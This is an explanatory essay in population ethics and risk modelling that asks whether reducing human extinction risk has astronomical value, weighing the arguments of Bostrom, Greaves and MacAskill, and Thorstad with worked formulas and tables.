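# Is Reducing Extinction Risk Astronomically Valuable, or Valuable Enough Without the Far Future?

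## What does it mean to say that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value?

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a given period, such as this century. The dangers usually discussed include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Since the 1980s, some moral philosophers have argued that lowering this probability even by a minute amount does more good than almost anything else people could do with the same effort, because everyone who might live after us depends on our not dying out first. Others agree that extinction would be terrible but deny that this conclusion follows. The dispute is partly about ethics, because it depends on how much the lives of people who do not yet exist should count, and partly about risk, because it also depends on what anyone can know about the next million or billion years.

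Much of the literature uses a wider notion, existential risk, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) divides it into four classes. The first is extinction. The others are permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had; flawed realization, in which humanity gets the technology but builds something irremediably bad with it; and subsequent ruination, in which a civilisation with good prospects later loses them permanently. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so our descendants' becoming a different species would not in itself be an existential catastrophe. The arithmetic is simplest for extinction, which leaves no human future to value, and authors commonly work it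 out for that case even when their conclusions concern existential risk in general.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The usual starting point is a thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom quotes at length. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which of the two differences is bigger. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he held that the difference between 99% and 100% is very much bigger. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would fill about four tenths of a second, counting from 5,000 years ago.

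If we count only deaths, the common answer is right. A war that kills 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive kills about 7.9 billion, and killing the rest adds about 80 million, so the first loss is 99 times the second. Parfit's answer therefore needs further premises. The survivors of the lesser war must have a good chance of rebuilding, because otherwise most of the future is already lost at 99%. The lives that would have followed must be good, and it must count as a loss that those people never exist.

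The simplest theory that implies this last premise is the total view in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. According to the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so an extra good life makes the world better no matter whose it is or when it is lived. Bostrom adopts roughly this view as a simplification. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists.

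One can also think extinction dreadful because it would leave our projects unfinished and end every culture, along with art and science. But it is not obvious that these losses grow in proportion to the number of people who would have lived, and the very large figures in this debate come from multiplying by that number.

### The change in risk and the size of the future

The standard way to value an act whose result is uncertain is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the act's expected value. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

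Now let p be the probability that humanity dies out during some period, say this century, and let U be the expected value of everything that happens afterwards if it does not. Extinction leaves nothing afterwards, so the expected value of the later future, as things stand today, is

(1 − p) × U + p × 0 = (1 − p) × U.

Suppose a measure lowers p by a small amount d and leaves U unchanged. The expected value of the later future then rises by d × U. The argument rests on this product of the change in the probability of survival and the value of the future given survival. The product does not depend on the level of p, so a cut from 20% to 19% is worth as much as a cut from 2% to 1%, provided U is the same in both cases. Because U is an expectation, it should already allow for every way in which things could go badly for later generations.

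Every estimate of the change in probability is small, so the conclusion depends on the size of U, for which authors usually substitute a number of future lives. Bostrom's most cautious figure is 10^16. He assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. The population is only an eighth of today's and nobody leaves the planet, but the assumption that humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable is far less cautious.

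Bostrom's larger figures include life beyond Earth. He estimates that the part of the universe our descendants could reach would support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, as emulations of human brains, the figure becomes 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. That estimate goes back to work he published in 2003, in which he argued that utilitarians who accept the total view should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

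These are all estimates of how many lives there could be. The product strictly requires the expected number, which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate in *The case for strong longtermism*. They consider a range of scenarios, each with a duration and a number of lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, there will be 10^4 centuries with 10^10 lives each, or 10^14 lives in all. The total is 10^27 if humanity spreads through the Solar System, 10^36 if it spreads across the Milky Way, and 10^45 if it fills the Milky Way with digital minds. Each total is then weighted by its probability, and because the totals differ so much, the largest scenario with any appreciable probability determines the result. A credence of just 0.01% in biological settlement of the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives on its own.

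Pessimism affects the total much less. Assigning a 50% chance to there being no future people at all only halves it.

Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They concede that a reader may distrust a case that depends on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they repeat their calculations with a low estimate of 10^18 and with a restricted estimate of 10^14, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

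If the future would hold 10^16 lives, a measure that cuts extinction risk by one in a million (0.0001 percentage points) saves an expected 10^10 lives. That is ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. The measure has a 999,999 in a million chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives, and all of its expected value comes from the remaining one in a million chance that it prevents extinction.

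| Future lives | What the figure assumes | Expected lives gained by a one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill, restricted) | Earth only; about a million years; 10 billion lives per century | 10^8 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom) | Earth only; a billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^10 |
| 10^24 (Greaves and MacAskill, main) | A floor for the probability-weighted average, with some weight on space settlement and digital minds | 10^18 |
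| 10^52 (Bostrom) | Space settlement, with most minds running on computers | 10^46 |

The last row treats the 10^52 figure as certain, but Bostrom gives it a 1% chance of being correct. He then considers cutting extinction risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which would still save 10^30 lives in expectation. His text puts the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which understates his result by a factor of ten billion, but the error doesn't affect his argument. Critics dispute the population figures, chiefly for what they leave out about risk in later centuries, but the range shows roughly what "astronomical" means in this literature.

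### Positive, very large, and larger than anything else

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this idea the astronomical value thesis, the name people now use for it. The thesis is that "the best available options for reducing existential risk today have astronomical value." Thorstad, a critic of the thesis, sets no numerical threshold for "astronomical", but his bar is evidently high, since he doubts that a gain worth forty-five times the value of the present century would be enough.

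Discussions of the thesis often conflate three claims: that reducing extinction risk has positive value, that this value is very large, and that it exceeds the value of every alternative by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). These claims need different premises, and an objection to one may not refute the others.

The definitions do not imply that reducing extinction risk has positive value. Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, though he thinks it is reasonable in most cases to suppose that it would be. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that future people might have terrible lives they cannot escape, before arguing for the conclusion in its title. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Nicholas Kruus (2025) splits the astronomical value thesis into a claim about the magnitude of the future's expected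 value and a claim about its sign, and points out that the usual calculations assume the sign is positive. They count human lives, assume the average one will be good for as long as the species lasts, and leave out any other creatures whose welfare matters. If U is negative, the same enormous numbers make a cut in extinction risk enormously harmful.

The value is very large only if people can change the probability of survival by more than a vanishing amount and the future given survival is long. One can also hold that the value is large but not astronomical. Riley Harris describes this position in *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper: if the risks really are severe, reducing them is "important, but not overwhelmingly important."

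The claim about alternatives has the most radical practical consequences, and it is comparative. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for what money can do in the near term. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with spending $250 billion on health systems. They estimate the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and suppose that the spending would reduce that chance by 1% of its current level. Each $100 would then add 200 million future lives on their main estimate and 200 on their low one, but only 0.02 on the restricted one, slightly fewer than bednets save.

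On the restricted estimate, the whole $250 billion programme would still be worth about 45 million expected lives, which is very large by ordinary standards. But spending the same amount on nets would save over 60 million lives, if their cost per life stayed constant. A programme can therefore have very large value without being the best use of the money. To argue that far-future benefits are greater even on the restricted estimate, Greaves and MacAskill turn to work on AI safety, which they estimate would save 100 lives per $100. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports this figure.

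Ordinary good works may also change the probability that humanity survives, for better or worse. Bostrom thinks that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. An asteroid survey or a vaccine programme should therefore be compared with bednets together with all their long-run effects, including any change in the probability of survival, which is also multiplied by U. Greaves and MacAskill set these knock-on effects aside. They think it unlikely that distributing nets is the best way to improve the far future, but accept that they haven't ruled it out. So reducing existential risk beats every alternative by many orders of magnitude only if U is large and the alternatives have little expected effect on survival.

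The three claims bear differently on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Greaves and MacAskill define the "far" future as anything beyond roughly a hundred years, and for them a strong longtermist has to show that the best far-future benefits available are many times greater than the best available sooner. This comparison may hold only at present levels of spending. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard argument is consistent with a world in which, once society spends 2% of its income on well-chosen safety measures, the far future is no longer the better use of additional money.

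### A count that stops after 75 years

A second argument for reducing extinction risk counts only what happens in about the next 75 years, within the possible lifetime of many people already born. Extinction in that period would still kill some eight billion people. One estimate, quoted in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, is that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth 7,000 lives on this sort of count, which would cost about $30 million to save through highly effective charities. That is more than a million times smaller than the 10^10 lives that the same cut in risk yields on Bostrom's cautious figure, so the value is no longer astronomical. It is still enormous, since a cut of one percentage point would be worth some 70 million lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the collection *Essays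 on Longtermism* (2025), Carl Shulman and Thornley argue from the interests of people alive today that governments should be doing much more to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter at all. They note that many citizens do not accept that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and that a government that did accept it would have reason to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk.

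## Does a higher risk of extinction make reducing it more valuable?

Threats to humanity more than 75 years away don't affect an estimate that counts only the next 75 years, but they do affect the astronomical case, because the far future has value only if humanity survives every century until then. If later dangers are as great as today's, the expected value of the future given survival (U) is much smaller than the usual figures suggest.

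Many people who hold the astronomical value thesis also think that the risk is alarmingly high. Toby Ord, a philosopher who argued for the thesis in *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in about the next hundred years at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that on a range of assumptions a high estimate of the risk makes reducing it less valuable, even though a likely disaster usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one. He grants his opponents expected value reasoning and the total view, so his case does not depend on ethical premises they reject.

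### The Ord-Adamczewski model

Ord devised the model behind this argument, and Sittler worked it out at length in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). Thorstad uses the name "Ord-Adamczewski model" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of his article, because Sittler is also known as Thomas Adamczewski.

The model makes three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk r of extinction, given survival up to its start. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after one. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on, and each century it survives adds v. The expected value of the future is therefore

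v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If a single century has value v, the whole future is worth 4v at an extinction risk of 20% per century and 999v at 0.1%.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is

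f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk adds half of v, the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it adds only v.

This is because r has two effects that offset each other. If the risk is 20% per century, a measure that prevents all extinction this century saves humanity in 20% of cases and gives it five more centuries on average in each. If the risk is 2%, the measure saves humanity in only 2% of cases but gives it fifty more centuries on average in each. The expected gain is one century either way. Sittler quotes Ord's summary that either there is not much future to come, or we cannot make a large absolute change in the chance of getting it, and there is "no sweet spot between these extremes."

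If a century holds ten billion lives, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth a billion lives. But the usual figures are far higher. At a constant risk of 20% per century, lowering the probability of extinction this century by one in a million saves an expected 50,000 lives, compared with ten billion on Bostrom's cautious estimate, which assumes humanity lasts a billion years. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting even ten thousand years is about one in five billion.

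Ord calls the calculation that misleads people the "trivial model". As Sittler reports it, the model multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by one minus the total risk of never reaching it. The algebra is correct, but it is a mistake to substitute this century's risk for the total risk, because that assumes a civilisation that reaches 2100 faces no further risk.

The pessimist's case is weaker still if we compare equal absolute cuts, as one might argue we should because cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is surely harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. An absolute cut of d is worth d × v/r, so removing a tenth of a percentage point from a risk of 0.2% is worth a hundred times as much as removing it from a risk of 20%. Ord and Sittler work with proportional cuts because they expect each further percentage point to be harder to remove when few remain. Pessimism would raise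 the value of a given effort only if that effort removed a larger share of a high risk than of a low one. This could happen if, for example, nobody had yet tried the easiest measures, but someone would have to show that it does.

### When later centuries are worth more

The constant v is the least realistic part of the model. Later centuries may contain more people, who may live longer and better lives. If v₁ is the value of the present century, v₂ that of the next, and so on, the gain from cutting this century's risk by the fraction f becomes

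f × [r·v₁ + r(1 − r)·v₂ + r(1 − r)²·v₃ + …].

The coefficients r, r(1 − r), r(1 − r)² and so on add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of the values of this century and every later one. At a risk of 20%, the present century has a weight of 20%, the next has 16%, the tenth has under 3%, and the fiftieth has about 0.0004%. A high risk concentrates the weight on the early centuries, when there has been little time for growth.

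Thorstad tries several patterns of growth. In the linear one, the i-th century is worth i times the present one; in the quadratic one, i² times; and in the cubic one, i³ times, which might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then has the following values:

| Value of the i-th century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
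|---|---|---|---|
| v (constant) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| i × v (linear) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| i² × v (quadratic) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| i³ × v (cubic) | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes reducing the risk more valuable at every level of risk, but it also makes that value more sensitive to how high the risk is. Under quadratic growth, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% values the same proportional cut about one ten-thousandth as much as someone who puts it at 0.2%. Thorstad concludes that growth alone cannot reconcile pessimism with the astronomical value thesis.

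The sum can increase without limit if exponential growth is fast enough to offset the risk. Sittler calculates that population growth of about 11% per century would exactly offset a risk of 10% per century. World population more than tripled in the last century, but neither Sittler nor Thorstad thinks such growth can continue indefinitely. Thorstad points out that if income per person kept rising at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

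However, growth does not have to be endless to defeat Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose each century is worth v for the next five centuries, after which the value jumps to a million times v and stays there. At a constant risk of 20%, the centuries after the jump have a combined weight of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth some 33,000v. The gain still cannot exceed the value of one century, but that century may be far more valuable than ours. None of Thorstad's growth patterns has this shape. He says that expansion into space "had better begin soon" if it is to help the pessimist, and the large gain in this example likewise depends on the jump coming soon.

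Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, includes one such pattern, a logistic curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. The report's standard example is a measure that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. If the measure works for five years, and both risk and value are constant, it is worth 0.0005 years of today's world, as the Ord-Adamczewski model implies. With logistic growth and the same constant risk, it is worth 180 years, more than 300,000 times as much. This second figure depends on the height at which the curve levels off. Muñoz Morán acknowledges large uncertainty about how value will develop, so the figure shows what would follow from an early and enormous expansion but gives little reason to expect one.

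### Protection that lasts

A treaty or an international institution might reduce the risk in later centuries as well as this one. This helps less than one would think. On the simple model, removing all risk for N centuries adds N × v, because it puts N safe centuries in front of the same dangerous future. Thorstad then supposes that a measure cuts the risk by the fraction f in every century for ever. The gain is now

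[f/(1 − f)] × v/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine tenths raises the value of the whole future from 4 centuries' worth to 49. Thorstad doubts that this gain of 45 centuries is astronomical, and to achieve it people today would have to make their distant descendants ten times safer. The value grows without limit as the permanent cut approaches 100%, but he knows of no proposal that would eliminate the risk for all time.

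Muñoz Morán suspects that few real measures have effects that last more than about 50 years, partly because political and technological change will weaken them and partly because someone else would probably have taken a similar step later. In the calculations, extra duration matters most for short-lived effects. With constant risk and value, extending a measure's effect from one year to 50 multiplies its worth by 47, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its worth by less than half, because humanity may well be extinct before the later years of protection.

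### A time of perils

The assumption so far has been that the risk stays at its present level for ever, or at some fixed fraction of it. Few people who think the risk is high today believe that it will. The estimates by Ord and by the Oxford conference concern roughly the present century, and Ord expects the danger to be far smaller if humanity gets through the next century or the next few. This is the time of perils hypothesis, on which the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets acquire the means of destroying themselves, and that some learn to control them in time.

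To model it, let the risk be r in each of the next N centuries, counting this one, and q in every century after that. The safe period, once humanity reaches it, is worth v(1 − q)/q, by the same formula as before. A measure that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Those extra chances bring some additional value during the perilous centuries and then, with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), they lead to the safe period. The total gain is

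f·r·v·[(1 − (1 − r)^N)/r + (1 − r)^(N−1)·(1 − q)/q].

Take a risk of 20%, a cut of a tenth, a perilous period of two centuries and a later risk of 0.01% per century. The first term in the bracket is 0.36/0.2, or 1.8. The second is 0.8 × 9,999, or about 7,999. Multiplying their sum by f × r, which is 0.02, gives about 160v. The first term can never contribute more than f × v, so almost everything depends on how quickly safety comes and how complete it is. Thorstad works out the same cut for other cases:

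| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

(At one point his text attaches the figure of 160v to a later risk of 0.1%, but his own formula gives 16v there.)

Thorstad illustrates the importance of N with two cases. In one, a person has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long and happy life after that. In the other, the same daily risk lasts a year. The first person will probably survive, and should put a lot of effort into improving the odds. The second has about a 4 in 10^36 chance of surviving, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

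Under the time of perils hypothesis, a higher risk does make a proportional cut more valuable, provided the danger passes soon. When the perilous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is very low, the gain is nearly proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which increases with r until r reaches 1/N and then declines. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20v when that risk is 2% and 160v when it is 20%. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth 7.5v at a risk of 2% and only 0.1v at 20%. Pessimism about the next several thousand years therefore undermines the astronomical value thesis, but pessimism about only the next century or two is compatible with it.

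If the later risk is 0.01% per century, humanity has an expected 10,000 safe centuries ahead, the same million years that Greaves and MacAskill assume in their restricted estimate. With ten billion lives per century and two perilous centuries at 20% risk each, a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk saves about 80 million expected lives, compared with 100 million in their estimate. Coming near Bostrom's ten billion without any growth in value would require a later risk of about one in a million per century.

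The danger might also return. Muñoz Morán models a future with two "great filters", periods of unusually high risk that a civilisation has to get through, each followed by a calmer period. On the report's default settings, the second filter lowers the value of mitigation by only about a fifth, because humanity has a good chance of getting through it. How the risk declines matters more. When value is constant, a measure that lasts five years is worth about 18 times as much under a single time of perils as under constant risk. If the risk instead decays gradually, at the rate the report assumes, the measure is worth only 5% more than under constant risk. That calculation stops after 120,000 years, which may leave out some of the benefit, but a gradual decline clearly raises the value of mitigation much less than an early fall does.

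### Is a constant risk a fair starting point?

Thorstad treats the time of perils hypothesis as a strong claim that needs positive support. His critics think that constant risk is also a strong claim. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Rendall (2024) points out in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that this seems modest but implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Rendall finds that much too pessimistic and cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years.

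Sittler finds this appeal to modesty less convincing. Surviving for a billion years means surviving ten million centuries in a row, and it doesn't seem so immodest to assign a tiny probability to a conjunction of ten million claims. Sittler thinks the answer depends on what causes the risk. If most of it comes from a few sources, such as pandemics and war between great powers, then a civilisation that has lasted a thousand centuries has almost certainly brought those sources under control, so its risk in later centuries must be lower.

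The alternative is Bostrom's picture, in which humanity draws new technologies from an urn without knowing which will prove fatal. If the urn is bottomless, past survival is little evidence about the next draw, and the risk may never fall. Even if humanity could eventually discover every technology, doing so may be dangerous. If 500 technologies each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving them all.

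Rendall replies with a distinction from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are "state risks", which threaten humanity for as long as it remains exposed to them. Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, looks more like a "transition risk", which is concentrated in the period when the technology arrives. It may kill everyone, but if it doesn't, the same danger need not recur every century. This reply is persuasive for AI, which on Ord's estimates accounts for a large part of the total risk. But it does not rule out further transition risks, one for each dangerous discovery still to be made.

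Critics also argue that uncertainty about the rate of risk is a reason to expect a long future. Rendall mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the *Stern Review* overstated the annual risk at least tenfold. Rendall argues that if we find both figures equally credible, the lower one should dominate our estimates for the distant future. He is right about how long humanity can expect to last, because the possible worlds with low risk are the ones that still contain people after 10,000 years. But it doesn't follow that reducing risk today is worth more. If the risk is constant, a proportional cut is worth f × v at every level of r, and therefore on average too. The worlds with long futures are those where this century's risk was small, so a proportional cut would have removed little risk. With constant value, a proportional cut can bring an astronomical gain only if the risk is substantial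 now and very small later in the same world.

### Wisdom and wealth

Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity would be safe once its wisdom caught up. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may yet acquire patience, prudence and a sense of common purpose. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom should increase so much or how it would reduce the risk, and he tries to estimate the effect of two of these virtues.

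One virtue is unity. A country that cares only about its own citizens counts only a fraction of what extinction would destroy. Thorstad uses the example of a country with 5% of the world's population. If it merged with all the others into a single actor, it would count twenty times as many people. Only India and China are that large, so for most countries the factor would be higher. Still, risk would have to fall two-thousandfold to go from 20% to 0.01%. Thorstad's figure measures only how much more a united world would care about survival, though, and the resulting fall in risk could be proportionally larger or smaller, depending on what safety costs. The other virtue is patience. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made some governments a little more far-sighted, but Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a system much more patient than they are.

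He takes an economic argument more seriously. In a 2020 paper on existential risk and growth, Leopold Aschenbrenner extends the Kuznets curve, the idea from environmental economics that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it becomes rich. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk increases with the output of consumer goods and decreases with the output of a separate safety sector. As people get richer, more consumption adds less and less to their welfare, while they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move labour and research into safety, and under certain conditions the risk falls towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

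Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but finds two gaps in it. First, pessimists mostly fear engineered pandemics and AI, which come from advances in technology rather than from consumption, and a result proved for risks from consumption need not hold for them. Research into safety can also create dangers. Some pessimists, including Ord, oppose developing the means to deflect asteroids because the same technology could direct one towards the Earth. Second, Aschenbrenner's result describes what a society would do if it allocated its resources optimally. Protection against extinction benefits every country, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it, and pessimists complain that the world spends far too little on it. Wealth gives people a reason to buy safety, but Aschenbrenner's proof does not address whether governments act on that reason.

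### Settling space

A species that lives on many planets is harder to destroy than one that lives on a single planet. Thorstad accepts this for natural dangers, since no asteroid will hit two planets at once. But Ord puts natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six, so eliminating it would hardly change the total. Most of that total comes from human activity, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists." Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached them, but we are millennia from building them, and the table above shows how a delay of that length affects the gain.

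Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that the settlements need not all survive. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to escape extinction, and might refuse all contact. A hostile AI or a dangerous idea can travel as a signal, but the signal can't harm a settlement that doesn't receive it. Great distances also make war difficult and give settlements less to fight about. If there were enough settlements, a small minority of isolated ones could keep the species going for a very long time.

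Readers of the post raised an objection that Rendall does not fully answer. An AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could send a probe rather than wait for someone to tune in, and a present-day spacecraft reaches Pluto in about ten years. Colonies within the solar system would also be more fragile than the Earth, because they would depend on advanced technology to keep their air breathable. Rendall answers that a machine would need strange motives to hunt down recluses, and that defenders who saw the attack coming would have the advantage. Both points may be correct, but the first also applies to remote communities on Earth. If a hostile AI would spare isolated colonists on Pluto because they don't matter to it, it might also spare isolated islanders, in which case it posed less of an extinction risk to begin with.

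### Advanced AI and lasting stability

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for a single article. This is a large omission, since many pessimists' hopes depend on AI doing so. It also limits what Thorstad can conclude. In the 2022 version, he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later one he says only that it is not well supported and that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The more cautious verdict fits the evidence he considers.

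Carl Shulman made the case for lasting safety in a 2022 comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post which argued that the risk will never fall to zero. He thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter, and production would become local enough to recover from any disruption. Space colonies would add protection. Aligned AI, whose goals match those of the people it serves, would block unaligned AI.

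Shulman's last and boldest argument is that advanced technology makes it possible to keep a policy in place indefinitely, for instance by having AI systems enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He adds that a changing world will tend to keep changing until it reaches a stable state, and will then stay there. He puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%. A participant in the same discussion who defended this view estimated the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, roughly the chance of encountering an alien civilisation.

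If q has that value, the risk of extinction is 20% in each of two perilous centuries, and safety is certain for a humanity that survives them, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000v. If the chance of reaching safety is only one half, the gain is still about 8,000v, because uncertainty about the transition reduces the total by a fixed factor and does not compound from century to century. Rendall, who also has in mind a single benign AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals, would put the probability that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. He concedes that this is a subjective judgement, but on the same assumptions even that probability leaves a gain worth many hundreds of centuries.

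The post that Shulman was answering gives reasons to expect the opposite. Old threats remain, people keep inventing new ones, and the knowledge and equipment needed to use them become cheaper. An AI that is aligned at first may not stay aligned. The post estimates an expected future of 8,200 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.2% per century. Another participant thought misaligned AI alone might pose a risk of 1–5% per century, even in a world that already had aligned AI. Defenders of Shulman's view answered that a misaligned AI can grow explosively only where there are unused resources to take, and that in a solar system already full of trillions of aligned machines, it would be outnumbered from the start.

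At a later risk of 1.2%, the cut that was worth 8,000v is worth about 1.4v. No one has data that could show which figure is closer to the truth. Shulman's mechanisms are physically possible, and unlike growing wisdom, they would not depend on each generation choosing well. But treaties that machines enforce for billions of years have no precedent, and the same machinery could just as easily preserve a tyranny. Humanity would then be safe from extinction but would still have suffered an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and v for each of those safe centuries might be low or even negative.

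## What do the published estimates of future lives leave out?

Most published totals of future lives, including Bostrom's 10^16, come from multiplying the number of people a place could hold by the time it will stay habitable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill calculates that it would take five million stick figures, each representing ten billion people, to show everyone still to come if ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*), Thorstad finds three faults in how people use such totals: they confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in one century, they ignore every danger except the one they hope to reduce, and they assume that people will fill whatever room there is.

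The title of Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* alludes to a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* on mistakes in moral mathematics. In comments under a forum post of the paper, Toby Ord complained that the allusion is unfair, because Parfit was correcting moral principles, whereas Thorstad disputes empirical assumptions about risk and population. Ord is right, and this limits what Thorstad's criticism can achieve. An assumption can be doubtful without being a mistake, and an expected value calculation should then still give it some weight.

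### One century and ten million centuries

Bostrom says that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth at least a hundred million lives, which is 10^-8 × 10^16. Thorstad asks which risk has fallen by this amount. If the per-century risk is always r, the cumulative risk over N centuries, meaning the probability of extinction at any time during them, is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Thorstad thinks the calculation makes sense only if the 10^-8 comes off the cumulative risk, because only then does it bring a 10^-8 chance of all 10^16 lives. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, humanity needs

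(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^-8, so r ≤ 1.8 × 10^-6 approximately.

(Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^-6, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) This risk is less than two in a million per century, about a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% that some pessimists assign to this century. A tiny cut in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous cut in per-century risk, most of it in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

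Ord replies that the measure Bostrom is evaluating only has to get humanity through the present danger, not bring about this enormous change, as long as there is some chance that later risk becomes very low for other reasons. That is the d × U calculation, which multiplies a cut in this century's risk by the expected value of the future given survival, and it involves no confusion between two kinds of risk. But 10^16 is the right figure for U only if a humanity that survives this century is almost certain to last the full billion years. Thorstad has found a real fault in Bostrom's number, but I think the fault is in the size of U.

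Ord cites the nautilus, whose lineage has survived for some 500 million years, as evidence that very low extinction risks are possible. But he chose it because it survived, so its record overstates the safety of a typical lineage. Humans also face risks from their own weapons, which the nautilus never has.

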